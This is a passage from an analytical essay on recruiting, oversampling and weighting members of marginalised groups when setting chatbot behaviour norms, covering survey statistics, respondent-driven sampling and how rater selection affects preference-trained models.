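The focus groups put more emphasis on impartiality, context and admitting uncertainty, and the developers on avoiding harm. The method explains some of this difference. Participants saw few plainly harmful replies, so they had little reason to propose rules against them. The researchers also counted a focus-group rule against racial and religious prejudice as impartiality, but counted rules about freedom from discrimination as human rights, which makes the two approaches look more different than they are.

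The participants' comments are better evidence of first-hand knowledge than the percentages. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot replied that the user was "no longer considered underprivileged" after five years as a software engineer. A participant worried that this would discourage someone from applying when cost was already a barrier. In another conversation, the chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to the digital divide. A participant said this was partly correct but left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens".

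### The missing comparison group

The study had no comparison group from the general public. Its participants differed from the developers in three ways: they came from marginalised communities, they didn't work at an AI company, and they discussed particular replies instead of drafting general principles. Any of these could have produced the different rules.

Bergman and colleagues conjecture that marginalised people may care especially about impartiality because others so often dismiss what they say. A simpler explanation is that many Americans want impartial chatbots. Anthropic's 2023 exercise gives this a little support, because its broadly representative sample also asked for objectivity. Huang and colleagues list balanced information among the public constitution's principles that have no close match in Anthropic's own. The public constitution also included a principle on flexibility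 towards people with disabilities, so a general sample can produce at least a broad rule about a minority's needs. The comments about Black schools and scholarships are more specific, and a general sample might well have missed them.

A better test would show the same conversations to groups from each community and groups from the general public, then have researchers list the problems raised without knowing which group raised them. If the general groups found nearly all the problems the community groups found, the argument for oversampling would be much weaker.

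*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) improved on the earlier method by letting participants hold their own conversations with a history tutor, so the results depended less on examples the researchers had chosen. Both of its groups, students at MIT and professionals from India, complained of "bias". The Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group stressed race and cultural framing, so a developer that only counted the word would have missed the difference. Neither group was meant to be representative.

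Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, came closer to testing whether lived experience helps people recognise harm. These Microsoft researchers held workshops with more than 100 disabled people, then asked evaluators with experience of disability to judge 525 chatbot responses. The harmful ones included telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check an egg, and giving someone afraid to leave the house a long list of things that could go wrong outside. One automated filter caught only 1 per cent of the responses the evaluators called harmful, and another caught only 2 per cent.

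The filters' failure doesn't show that non-disabled people would have missed the same harms. Better evidence comes from a fifth rater, who had tested AI systems for flaws but had no experience of disability. This rater settled 143 disagreements between the evaluators, and flagged fewer subtle harms than evaluators whose own experience matched the type of harm. But this was one person, judging only cases on which the evaluators with lived experience had themselves disagreed. Those evaluators also tended to give the highest harm ratings to prompts closest to their own disability, which could reflect either insight or partiality.

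### Legal counsel before parole officers

*Community Models*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), gives a clearer example of knowledge that a general sample might lack. CIP adapted the process it had used with Anthropic so that any community could write rules for a chatbot. The chatbot checked each draft reply against the rules and revised it before answering, so the model didn't need retraining.

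One of the communities was the Second Life Project, whose members were returning to society after long prison sentences. They wanted a safe place to ask questions, because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them to parole agents. Their rules required the chatbot to always prioritise legal counsel over contacting a parole officer. Someone who has never been on parole might recommend the opposite, since contacting the officer sounds responsible.

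CIP thinks panels of outside experts would probably have missed this need, but it doesn't describe giving any panel the same task. A panel of AI researchers might well miss it, but a defence lawyer who handles parole cases might raise it.

Developers can also learn about some dangers from published sources. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests models on situations described in the public record. In one, a model tells an undocumented Afghan girl, trafficked in Tehran, to contact the transit police. She has a formal right to protection, but going to the police could get her detained. Researchers who can find such a case in public documents may not need to recruit trafficked children to learn about it. Published sources are less useful for dangers that nobody has written down, or that people would describe only to someone they trust.

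People can also know about a danger without knowing the best response to it. The word "always" in the Second Life rule could cause trouble, because someone on parole who must report a change of address within two days might miss the deadline while waiting for a lawyer. Former prisoners can explain why calling the officer is risky, but a developer should still ask parole lawyers to check the rule. Bergman and colleagues similarly found that some of their participants' preferences conflicted with expert advice.

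People in the communities often didn't use the finished chatbots much. CIP says this is because anyone can instruct a personal chatbot to suit their own needs, so shared rules matter more for systems that people can't control, such as software that manages a court's caseload. This is plausible for people who know what to ask for. Someone released from prison last week may not know that talking to a therapist is risky, so they wouldn't think to tell the chatbot about the risk.

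### Who reaches the room

Even when a group has important knowledge, the members who reach a focus group may not be the ones who have it. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes how a journalist offered him a story because he is Black and she isn't. Neither of them had grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. Táíwò was a professor whose parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, and he thinks that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he and the journalist would probably never have had that phone call.

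Táíwò argues that education, immigration rules and prison all affect who gets to take part in influential discussions. The people asked to speak for a group are often included because their lives have differed from those of its worst-off members. If everyone else defers to them, the group's best-placed members can gain control of its agenda, which he calls elite capture.

This objection applies to studies of chatbots. Google DeepMind's participants had to speak fluent English and join a video call. Microsoft's researchers recruited workshop participants through a disability employee network, which is unlikely to reach people whose disability keeps them out of work.

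Recruiting more people by the same route doesn't remove this bias. Suppose a fifth of a community have been homeless, and these people are a quarter as likely as their neighbours to join a paid video call. They would make up about 6 per cent of recruits, and a panel of 12 would have nearly an even chance of including none of them. A panel of 120 would include about seven, while a representative panel of that size would include 24.

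Seven people may be too few to show how common a problem is, but they can still tell a developer about one that nobody on the smaller panel had encountered. They may also know about other people's experiences. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), people labelling data referred to "women in my family" as well as to themselves. Without an imperfect panel, the developer may consult only its own staff. Táíwò accepts that listening to whoever is in the room is often better than what came before, but he thinks that is a very low standard.

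He would rather change who gets into the room and what they do there. In 2014, residents of Flint, Michigan, reported their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad, while officials insisted it was safe. Residents gave sampling kits to their neighbours and worked with scientists, whose tests discredited an official report on lead. Laboratories could identify the problem that residents had already noticed. A developer could similarly work with groups such as the Second Life Project, hold meetings where people already gather, and check what it hears against case records.

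Philosophers disagree about how far outsiders should accept a marginalised group's testimony without question. Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, argue that people have a duty to defer to members of such a group about their experience of marginalisation, unless a stronger reason outweighs it. In one of their examples, a non-binary person says that putting mermaids and aliens on the signs for gender-neutral toilets is harmful. Tilton and Toole reply that someone who accepts this without asking why won't recognise the same problem elsewhere. They would give such testimony special weight, meaning that people should take it seriously and investigate it, not count it twice in a vote.

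For writing behaviour norms, Tilton and Toole have the better argument. A developer that bans the term "illegal aliens" without understanding why people object to it will miss the next insulting term. Bergman and colleagues kept participants' reasons alongside the draft rules, which would help a developer apply the rules to new cases.

### Enough people for the knowledge to surface

If the argument from knowledge holds, a developer needs enough members of a group for someone to mention each important problem. Suppose each recruit has a chance *q* of knowing about a problem and raising it. With *n* recruits, the chance that at least one does so is:

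1 − (1 − q)^n

If one former prisoner in 20 would raise the danger of talking to a parole department's therapist, a developer that recruits ten former prisoners has a 40 per cent chance of hearing about it. Recruiting 60 raises the chance to 95 per cent, and going from 60 to 200 adds less than 5 percentage points. These figures hold only if what each recruit knows is independent of what the others know. Sixty people from one support group may all know about the same dangers, so it would be better to recruit from several cities and prisons.

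The developer can learn from these groups without giving them extra weight in a vote. It can weight the 60 former prisoners' answers down to their population share and still know about the therapist. The argument also doesn't support giving these groups extra places on every subject. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect diverse knowledge to help most when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on particular experience.

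But the developer also has to avoid discarding this knowledge after collecting it. In the Second Life Project, every voter knew about life after prison. If the 60 former prisoners proposed the same rule in a sample of 1,000 like Anthropic's, most of the other 940 people might vote "pass" or "disagree" because they know nothing about parole, and the rule would miss the cut-off. The developer should still investigate the warning, even if only one person gives it.

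## What oversampling costs and what reweighting undoes

If former prisoners fill 60 of the 1,000 places in a survey instead of 10, 50 fewer places remain for everyone else. A developer that oversamples one group learns slightly less about the rest of the population. Statisticians can calculate how much less, and they can weight the answers so that the extra places don't give the group extra influence on the overall result.

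Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* gives a typical case from US polling. In March of an election year, 291 of the 2,254 people Pew surveyed were Hispanic, close to their share of the population. In June, Pew wanted to study Hispanic Americans in more depth, so it included 543 of them in a sample of 2,245, or 24 per cent. It then weighted their answers down to their share of the population, about 15 per cent.

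### A group that makes up 2 per cent

Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people about a proposed rule for a chatbot, and wants to know what one group thinks of it. The group makes up 2 per cent of the population, so a proportional sample includes 20 of its members. If *p* is the proportion of people who favour the rule and *n* is the number surveyed, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

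The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split. If ten of 20 members favour the rule, the margin is about 22 percentage points, so true support in the group could be anywhere from 28 to 72 per cent. If the developer recruits 200 members instead, the margin falls to about 7 points.

The group now has 20 per cent of the places. To estimate support in the whole population, the developer weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each member of the group gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1, and everyone else gets 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. The 200 members then have a total weight of 20 and the other 800 people have 980, so the group again makes up 2 per cent of the total.

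This correction makes the overall result less precise, because 98 per cent of it now depends on 800 people instead of 980. To see by how much, assume that people answer independently and that their answers all have the same variance, σ². The plain average of *n* answers has a variance of σ²/n. The weighted average has a variance of σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², where Σw is the sum of the weights and Σw² is the sum of their squares. Dividing the second variance by the first gives a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, which Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, recommend for planning surveys:

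design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Here Σw is 1,000, and Σw² is 200 × 0.1² + 800 × 1.225² = 1,202.5, so the design effect is 1.20. Dividing 1,000 by it gives an effective sample size of about 832, which means the weighted survey is as precise about the whole population as a simple random sample of 832 people. Its overall margin is 3.4 points, compared with 3.1 for a proportional sample. In exchange for that 0.3-point increase, the developer narrows the margin for the group by 15 points.

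A developer with more money could keep all 980 other people and add 180 members, for a total of 1,180. The effective sample size would then be about 1,018 and the overall margin of error would stay at 3.1 points, so the extra interviews would barely improve the overall result but wouldn't harm it.

Kish's formula assumes that opinion varies equally within each group, and Kalton and colleagues give an example in which this is misleading. A region with 20 per cent of a country's population gets half the places in a survey, and the formula gives a design effect of 1.36. But if the survey measures something true of half the people in the small region and only 5 per cent of those in the large one, the national estimate has 8 per cent less variance than a proportional sample would give, because the extra interviews are in the region where answers vary most. For less extreme differences, they consider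 the formula accurate enough for most planning.

### A majority that depends on the weights

Suppose 90 per cent of the group and 45 per cent of everyone else favour the rule. With the weights, overall support is 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 45 = 45.9 per cent, so the rule fails. If the developer leaves out the weights, support is 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 45 = 54 per cent and the rule passes.

The margin of error does not reveal this, because it covers only chance variation in who is drawn, not the effect of 180 extra members on one side. The weighted result is 45.9 per cent with a margin of 3.4 points, clearly below half. The unweighted result is 54 per cent with a margin of 3.1 points, which looks just as clearly above half.

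The rule passes whenever the group's share of the total weight is above (50 − 45) / (90 − 45) = 11.1 per cent. A group with 2 per cent of the population reaches that share when each member counts a little over six times as much as anyone else. Without the weights, each member counts 12.25 times as much.

The figure of 12.25 came from the number of members the developer recruited. Nobody chose it on the ground that members have far more at stake, though someone could defend a figure like that this way. If the budget had covered only 100 members, each would have counted about 5.4 times as much as anyone else, unweighted support would have been 49.5 per cent, and the rule would have failed. A developer that wants to give a group extra influence should choose the group's share of the total weight and defend that choice, which it can do whether it has recruited 20 members or 200. Once the share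 is set, recruiting more members only makes the estimate of their views more precise.

The same arithmetic applies to the US residents in OpenAI's 2025 survey, who held about a third of the places but make up about 4 per cent of humanity. To match world population, each would need a weight of about 0.12, and everyone else would need about 1.43. Removing this eightfold overrepresentation would produce a design effect of 1.38 and raise the overall margin of error from 3.1 to about 3.6 points, a modest loss of precision. Weighting could not add the views of people in countries where OpenAI recruited nobody, because there would be no responses to weight.

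### How many places to give a small group

Nothing so far explains why the group should get 200 places and not 50 or 500. Survey statisticians have several rules for dividing a sample among groups, each designed for a different goal.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, aims at the most precise overall result. Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, give the formula:

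places for a group = n × (N × S) / (sum of N × S over all groups)

Neyman allocation gives each group places in proportion to N × S, where N is the group's population and S is the standard deviation of its members' answers, a measure of how much they disagree. If S is the same in every group, places are proportional to population, so a group with 2 per cent of the population gets 20 of 1,000 places and is not oversampled.

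For the rule in the example, it gives the group even fewer places, 12. The standard deviation of answers to a yes-no question is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who answer yes. This is 0.30 for the members, who mostly agree with one another, and about 0.50 for everyone else. The group would get more than 20 places only if its members disagreed with one another more than other people did. If they were evenly split and 98 per cent of everyone else favoured the rule, they would get 68.

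In a survey about many norms, the best allocation for one question can be a poor one for another. *Stratification* adds that the best allocation usually gains little over a proportional one, so survey designers often prefer proportional allocation. The case for oversampling a small group therefore has to rest on wanting to know what that group thinks, rather than on improving the overall result.

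M. D. Bankier's power allocation, from 1988, lets a survey designer choose how much that matters. It makes a group's places proportional to:

(size of the group)^q × (relative variation of its answers)

If relative variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is the same in every group, only the exponent q matters. Setting q to 1 gives a proportional sample, setting it to 0.5 gives square-root allocation, and setting it to 0 gives every group the same number of places. In the example, everyone else outnumbers the group by 49 to 1. The square root of 49 is 7, so square-root allocation gives the group one place in eight, or 125 places.

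| Allocation | Members | Everyone else | Margin for the group | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (q = 1) | 20 | 980 | 21.9 | 3.1 |
| Square root (q = 0.5) | 125 | 875 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| The 200 places above (q ≈ 0.36) | 200 | 800 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Equal (q = 0) | 500 | 500 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The first extra places narrow the group's margin of error the most and widen the overall margin the least. Going from 20 members to 125 narrows the group's margin by 13 points and widens the overall margin by 0.2. Going from 200 to 500 narrows the group's margin by only 2.5 points and widens the overall margin by 0.9.

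Bankier's full formula can give different allocations for the same yes-no question, because relative variation depends on which answer the developer counts. Suppose q is 0.5, and 90 per cent of the group and 45 per cent of everyone else favour the rule. The group gets 41 places if the developer counts people who favour the rule, but 321 if it counts people who oppose it, although the opinions are the same in both cases. For surveys about norms, it is safer to leave out relative variation and use only the size of each group.

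A simple power allocation may lose little compared with the optimal design. In *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, Molefe and Clark found that it does nearly as well, even when the aim is to minimise a criterion that N. T. Longford proposed in 2006. Longford's criterion also contains an exponent, q, that sets the importance of large groups relative to small ones, so someone still has to choose its value.

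More elaborate allocation rules also require guesses about answers that nobody has collected yet. Keto and Pahkinen tested several rules on a Finnish register of 9,815 flats for sale in 14 districts. For each rule they drew 1,500 samples of 112 flats and estimated the total price of the flats in every district. They assumed the surveyor wouldn't know how prices varied, so they divided up the sample using the size of the flats instead. The average error for a district was about 16.5 per cent with either equal or proportional allocation, 17.6 per cent with Bankier's rule and 18.4 per cent with Neyman's. Their estimates for each district also used data from other districts, which suits some allocations better than others, so the order might be different in a survey that uses ordinary weights. A developer that has to guess how divided former prisoners are about a rule has a similar problem to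 the surveyor who doesn't know how prices vary.

### Several small groups at once

Oversampling one group is cheap because it leaves most of the sample for everyone else. Advocates rarely have only one group in mind, though. Suppose a developer keeps the sample at 1,000 and gives 200 places each to several groups that don't overlap, each with 2 per cent of the population:

| Groups with 200 places each | Places for everyone else | Weight of each other person | Design effect | Effective sample | Overall margin |
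|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 832 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 600 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 649 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 400 | 2.35 | 2.21 | 451 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 200 | 4.60 | 4.24 | 236 | 6.4 |

With four groups, only 200 people represent the remaining 92 per cent of the population. The developer knows as much about each small group as about everyone else combined, and the overall margin of error has doubled. If the developer also dropped the weights, the four groups, which together make up 8 per cent of the population, would have 80 per cent of the influence.

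Survey researchers sometimes trim very large weights, which means capping them at some maximum. Kalton and colleagues suggest this when weights that correct for non-response reduce precision too much. Trimming also moves influence from one group to another, even though it looks like a technical adjustment. If the developer capped weights at 3, the 200 other people would have a total weight of 600 and the four groups would still have 80, so the groups' combined share of the weight would rise from 8 to nearly 12 per cent. That could change the result on a close question.

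Square-root allocation works better, giving each of the four groups about 93 places and leaving about 630 for everyone else. The margin of error is about 10 points for each group and only 3.6 overall. Kalton and colleagues reach a similar compromise for a country with eight provinces, where the two smallest each have 2 per cent of the population. Equal samples from all eight produce a design effect of 1.77, which reduces 5,000 interviews to an effective sample of 2,825. Kish's compromise gives each of the two smallest provinces 411 interviews instead of 625 and lowers the design effect to 1.22.

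Unlike provinces, the groups that a developer might want to oversample can overlap. A disabled former prisoner who labels data, for example, belongs to three of them. This overlap saves places in the sample, since one person adds to what the developer knows about all three groups. It also makes the weights harder to calculate, because the developer needs to know how many people belong to each combination of groups, and official statistics may not include that.

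### What happened in two AI surveys

Haimson, Mayworm and colleagues (2025), in *AI Attitudes Among Marginalized Populations in the U.S.*, surveyed 742 people about whether AI would improve their lives and work, whether they viewed it positively and whether they expected to use it. According to the lead author's account for the University of Michigan School of Information, the survey combined a nationally representative sample with an oversample of transgender, nonbinary and disabled people and racial minorities. If 1 per cent of US adults were nonbinary, a proportional sample of 742 would have included about seven of them, too few for a reliable comparison with other groups.

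Nonbinary and transgender participants had the most negative views of AI, and women were less likely than men to view it positively, according to a press release from the University of Michigan School of Information. Disabled participants were also more negative than non-disabled ones, but Black participants tended to be more positive, so a developer that treated marginalised people as a single group could have missed both patterns. The oversample made these comparisons possible, but an attitude to AI in general is not a view about any particular norm. Someone who dislikes AI might want a more cautious chatbot or no chatbot at all.

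A national average needs weights to correct for oversampling, but comparisons between groups don't, because each group's average uses only its own members' answers. In an invented example, nonbinary people give AI an average score of 3 out of 7 and everyone else gives it 5. If nonbinary people are 15 per cent of the sample but 1 per cent of the population, the overall score is 4.7 without weighting and 4.98 with it. The press release from the University of Michigan School of Information calls the whole 742-person survey nationally representative, which is accurate for a sample that includes extra members of small groups only if the results are weighted.

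The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents that oversampled Black and Asian people, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the UK population. In the weighted results, 39 per cent of the public were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people. The Data resources training network's *Attitudes to AI* tells anyone who reuses the data to apply the weights in every analysis.

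The researchers wanted at least 380 people from each minority ethnic group, for a margin of error of about 5 points. They compared nine survey providers and chose the one best able to reach these groups, but its panel had only 353 Black members. They invited all 353, and 198 answered. Black people make up roughly 4 per cent of the UK population, so a proportional sample would have had about 140. Oversampling therefore improved the margin only from about 8 points to 7. The researchers reached 433 Asian people, too few to analyse people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese background separately, though their views may differ.

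Both margins are valid only if the people who answered resemble a random draw from their group, and weighting doesn't guarantee this. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* gives an example from the Cooperative Election Study, a very large US survey. Although the survey is weighted to match the country as a whole, 13.5 per cent of its respondents who had been victims of crime were Black, compared with 26 per cent in FBI figures.

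A sample can also match a population on a few traits but differ from it in opinions about AI. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares a nationally representative US sample from 2024 with one from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, but its members were more educated and more liberal, had used AI more, and saw less risk in it. If a developer recruited 200 disabled people from a similar website, it could weight them down to their share of the population and still misjudge what disabled people think.

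### Groups that nobody can list

The Ada Lovelace Institute had a panel that recorded its members' ethnicity. No such record exists for data workers, many of whom work for subcontractors. One way to find them is to ask a random sample of people whether they do this work. If data workers make up 0.7 to 1.9 per cent of the world's population, as the World Bank's figures for online microwork would imply, a developer would have to ask about 10,000 to 30,000 people to find 200.

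The wide range in these estimates matters less for weighting. Suppose again that 90 per cent of data workers and 45 per cent of everyone else favour a rule. Overall support is 45.3 per cent if data workers are 0.7 per cent of the population and 45.9 per cent if they are 1.9 per cent. A developer that doesn't know which estimate is right can still be confident that the rule lacks a majority. Finding a fair cross-section of the workers is much harder than weighting them.

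Recruiting at workplaces would be cheaper than questioning tens of thousands of people, but colleagues tend to resemble one another, so the tenth person from an office adds less information than the first. Kalton and colleagues give the design effect as 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of people from each site and ρ measures how alike they are. If a developer recruits 20 people from each of ten outsourcing offices and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the 200 workers provide about as much information as 103 chosen independently. Colleagues who follow the same manager's instructions may be more alike, and if ρ is 0.2, the equivalent number falls to about 42. Workplace recruitment would also miss everyone who labels data at home.

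Public health researchers faced the same difficulty with people who inject drugs, and developed respondent-driven sampling to deal with it. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, explain how it works. Researchers start with a few members of the group and usually pay each of them to recruit up to three others they know. The new recruits do the same, until the sample is large enough. People who know many other members are more likely to receive an invitation, so the researchers divide each person's weight by their number of contacts:

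estimate = Σ(answer / contacts) / Σ(1 / contacts)

Suppose that half of 100 recruits know 20 other data workers each, and the other half know five each. In the well-connected half, 80 per cent favour a rule, compared with 40 per cent in the other half. Without weighting, 60 per cent of the recruits favour it. The formula gives each well-connected recruit a weight of 1/20 and each of the others 1/5, which lowers the estimate to 48 per cent.

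The theory behind this formula needs strong assumptions. Researchers must pick the first participants with a probability proportional to their number of contacts. Contacts must be mutual. Participants must invite their contacts at random and know how many they have. Everyone invited must accept, and the number of people a participant recruits must not depend on that participant's characteristics. The theory also allows the same person to enter the sample more than once.

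Data workers would probably break several of these assumptions. Researchers would likely start with people they can already find, such as union officials. A moderator angry about her pay may invite colleagues who feel the same way, and those who have signed non-disclosure agreements may refuse. A home worker in Cairo may never have met another data worker. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Gile, Johnston and Salganik, 2012) proposes ways to check the assumptions, but a check can only reveal that a chain has gone wrong. Goel and Salganik (2009) mention a more basic problem, that people who don't use drugs often try to join studies of drug users for the money. A developer offering $50 to data workers would need to check that the people who respond do data work.

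Even when every assumption holds, the results can be very imprecise. In 2010, Goel and Salganik tested the method on 85 social networks that other researchers had mapped: one of 4,430 people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs, and the friendship networks of 84 US schools. For each network, they simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people and compared the estimates with the known true figures. The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but individual studies were often far off. The median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11.0 in Colorado Springs. None of 91 earlier studies in a review they cite had planned for a design effect above 2.5.

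The standard margins of error did not reflect this. Ranges meant to contain the true figure 95 per cent of the time typically did so only 52 per cent of the time in Colorado Springs and 62 per cent in the schools. Weighting by number of contacts made little difference to accuracy for most characteristics. It helped when a characteristic was linked to having many contacts, as drug dealing was and as union membership among data workers might be.

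The trouble arises because friends resemble one another. A chain of recruits that starts among English-speaking graduates may take a long time to reach anyone else. Goel and Salganik's 2009 paper uses the term "bottlenecks" for the places where chains rarely cross from one part of a group to another. Among data workers, the obvious bottlenecks include language, country and employer. Field studies agree with the simulations. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects* looks at nine studies of groups at risk of HIV in six countries, and warns that planning for a design effect of 2 may not be enough.

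Suppose a developer recruits 200 data workers this way. With the design effect from the schools, their answers are about as precise as those of 34 people chosen at random, and the group's margin of error is about 17 points instead of 7. With the Colorado Springs design effect, the equivalent is about 18 people, fewer than the 20 that a proportional sample would include from a 2 per cent group. Getting the margin back to 7 points would take roughly 1,200 to 2,200 recruits.

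Two hundred data workers who recruited one another could still warn a developer about a dangerous instruction. But if 62 per cent of them favoured a rule, the developer couldn't conclude that most data workers favour it.

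## Whether the make-up of the sample changes the model

Even if a developer overcomes these difficulties and recruits a fair cross-section of data workers, their ratings may have little effect on the chatbot, because training can shrink or enlarge a group's influence. Researchers have started to test how much the choice of raters matters. They first let panels choose between finished models, and later trained models on different people's ratings.

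### How weights enter training

Most of the training experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Each comparison has a loss, a number that is high when the model favours the response the rater rejected. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss. A developer can give raters different weights like this:

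total loss = Σ (weight of rater × average loss on that rater's comparisons) / Σ (weight of rater)

Averaging within each rater matters because some raters make fewer comparisons than others. Suppose data workers hold 200 of 1,000 places, but have time for only 10 comparisons each while everyone else makes 40. The data workers then supply 2,000 of the 34,000 comparisons. If every comparison counts equally, they have 20 per cent of the places but only about 6 per cent of the weight in training. The formula above restores their share to 20 per cent, and the developer can then lower or raise it by changing the weights.

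Extra places can also lose their effect before training starts. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce several people's ratings to a majority vote and train on the result. Suppose three raters judge each pair of responses, and the members of one group always disagree with everyone else. If the group supplies 10 per cent of raters, it wins the vote on only 2.8 per cent of pairs. If it supplies 20 per cent, it wins on 10.4 per cent, still about half its share of the raters.

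The strength of training matters too. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of comparisons came from people who preferred gentle answers and 70 per cent from people who preferred blunt ones. The table shows how often a model that starts evenly balanced gives the gentle answer after training with strength β:

| Weight share of people who prefer gentle answers | Gentle answers at β = 1 | Gentle answers at β = 5 |
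|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 40% | 40% | 12% |
| 45% | 45% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% |

At β = 5, raising the group's weight share from 30 to 40 per cent makes the model gentle about 10 percentage points more often. Raising it from 40 to 60 per cent adds 77 points. The same amount of overweighting can therefore change a model a little or a lot, depending on how close the raters were to an even split.

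### Panels that choose a finished model

In the first experiment, which involved no training, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 English-speaking people and 21 language models in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants wrote an opening message on a topic of their choice, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset includes samples from the UK and the US that roughly match census figures on age, ethnicity and gender.

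The researchers drew many panels from the US sample. They treated the model each panel's members had rated highest as that panel's choice, then calculated how well it suited other Americans. Some panels were representative and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 men served the population worse than representative panels of the same size, but panels of 100 white people seemed to serve the average American at least as well as representative ones, while leaving non-white people worse off.

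Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 per cent of a population is white. Model A is preferred by 60 per cent of white people and 35 per cent of everyone else, and the rest prefer model B. Overall, 52.5 per cent prefer A. Because the margin is small, a random panel of 100 picks A only about 69 per cent of the time, while a panel of 100 white people picks it about 98 per cent of the time. The white panel is better at finding the overall favourite, but most non-white people prefer B. A developer that judged its panels only by average satisfaction would choose the white one.

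The most popular of the 21 models was people's top choice only 45 per cent of the time it was shown, usually alongside three others. Changing the panel can change who is disappointed, but most people would have preferred a different model whichever of these won.

The panels could choose only from models that companies had already built, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a developer trained a new model on each panel's ratings. Kirk and colleagues say that doing so would have been the ideal test. One model rose seven places when the researchers counted only people in Africa, and another fell seven places in Asia, but the rankings were noisy. The top ten models came out fairly close together in random samples of 100 people, so some of the differences between groups may be chance. People also chose their own topics, so two groups could rate a model differently because they had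 asked it about different things.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and scored each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses came from a model without safety filters, so that raters would see some bad ones.

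Groups judged the same set of responses differently. Men rated them 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven existing models and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

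The choice of raters changed the models by a modest amount. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 5.0 points, and using white people's ratings instead of Black people's raised it by 4.7 points. Using women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points.

Black raters had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, so their ratings may have given the models less reason to change. The results therefore don't show that white raters care more about emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini also scored the models by its own standard of emotional awareness. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but a model it scores lower might suit Black users better.

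The researchers found larger differences when they changed how they handled disagreement between raters. About three people had rated each response, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. The table shows how far toxicity fell, compared with a model that had no extra training:

| What the researchers did with conflicting ratings | Fall in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
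| Averaged them | 22.9 |
| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Used one rater's answer | 14.6 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 8.4 points, more than any change of rater group. Part of the gap between the top and bottom rows probably comes from the amount of data, since requiring unanimity throws most of the ratings away. That can't explain the whole gap, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping them all. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects the rating of a person who found a response very toxic when two others didn't mind it.

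A developer could therefore recruit extra women to make a model less toxic and then lose the benefit by taking a majority vote. But these results cover only prompts about gender, fairly small models and two rich countries. Counting lower toxicity as better also suits some norms more than others, and nobody could use a toxicity scale to decide whether a model should give its opinion on abortion.

### Disagreement inside a group

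The six groups in the experiment were also far from united. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white raters, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. Even Black raters, who agreed with each other most, disagreed 56 per cent as much as they would have if their ratings had been shuffled at random.

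Because members of a group differ in their ratings, adding a few of them to a panel may not capture the group's view. Ten extra conservatives would add ten rather different sets of ratings, and the average of so few could easily miss what most conservatives think. A model trained on a group's ratings will also disappoint many of that group's members.

Disagreement needn't mean that some raters are careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in how inconsistent individual raters were in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. A developer therefore has little reason to weight demographic groups differently on the ground that some are more reliable raters than others.

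### A panel chosen by lottery

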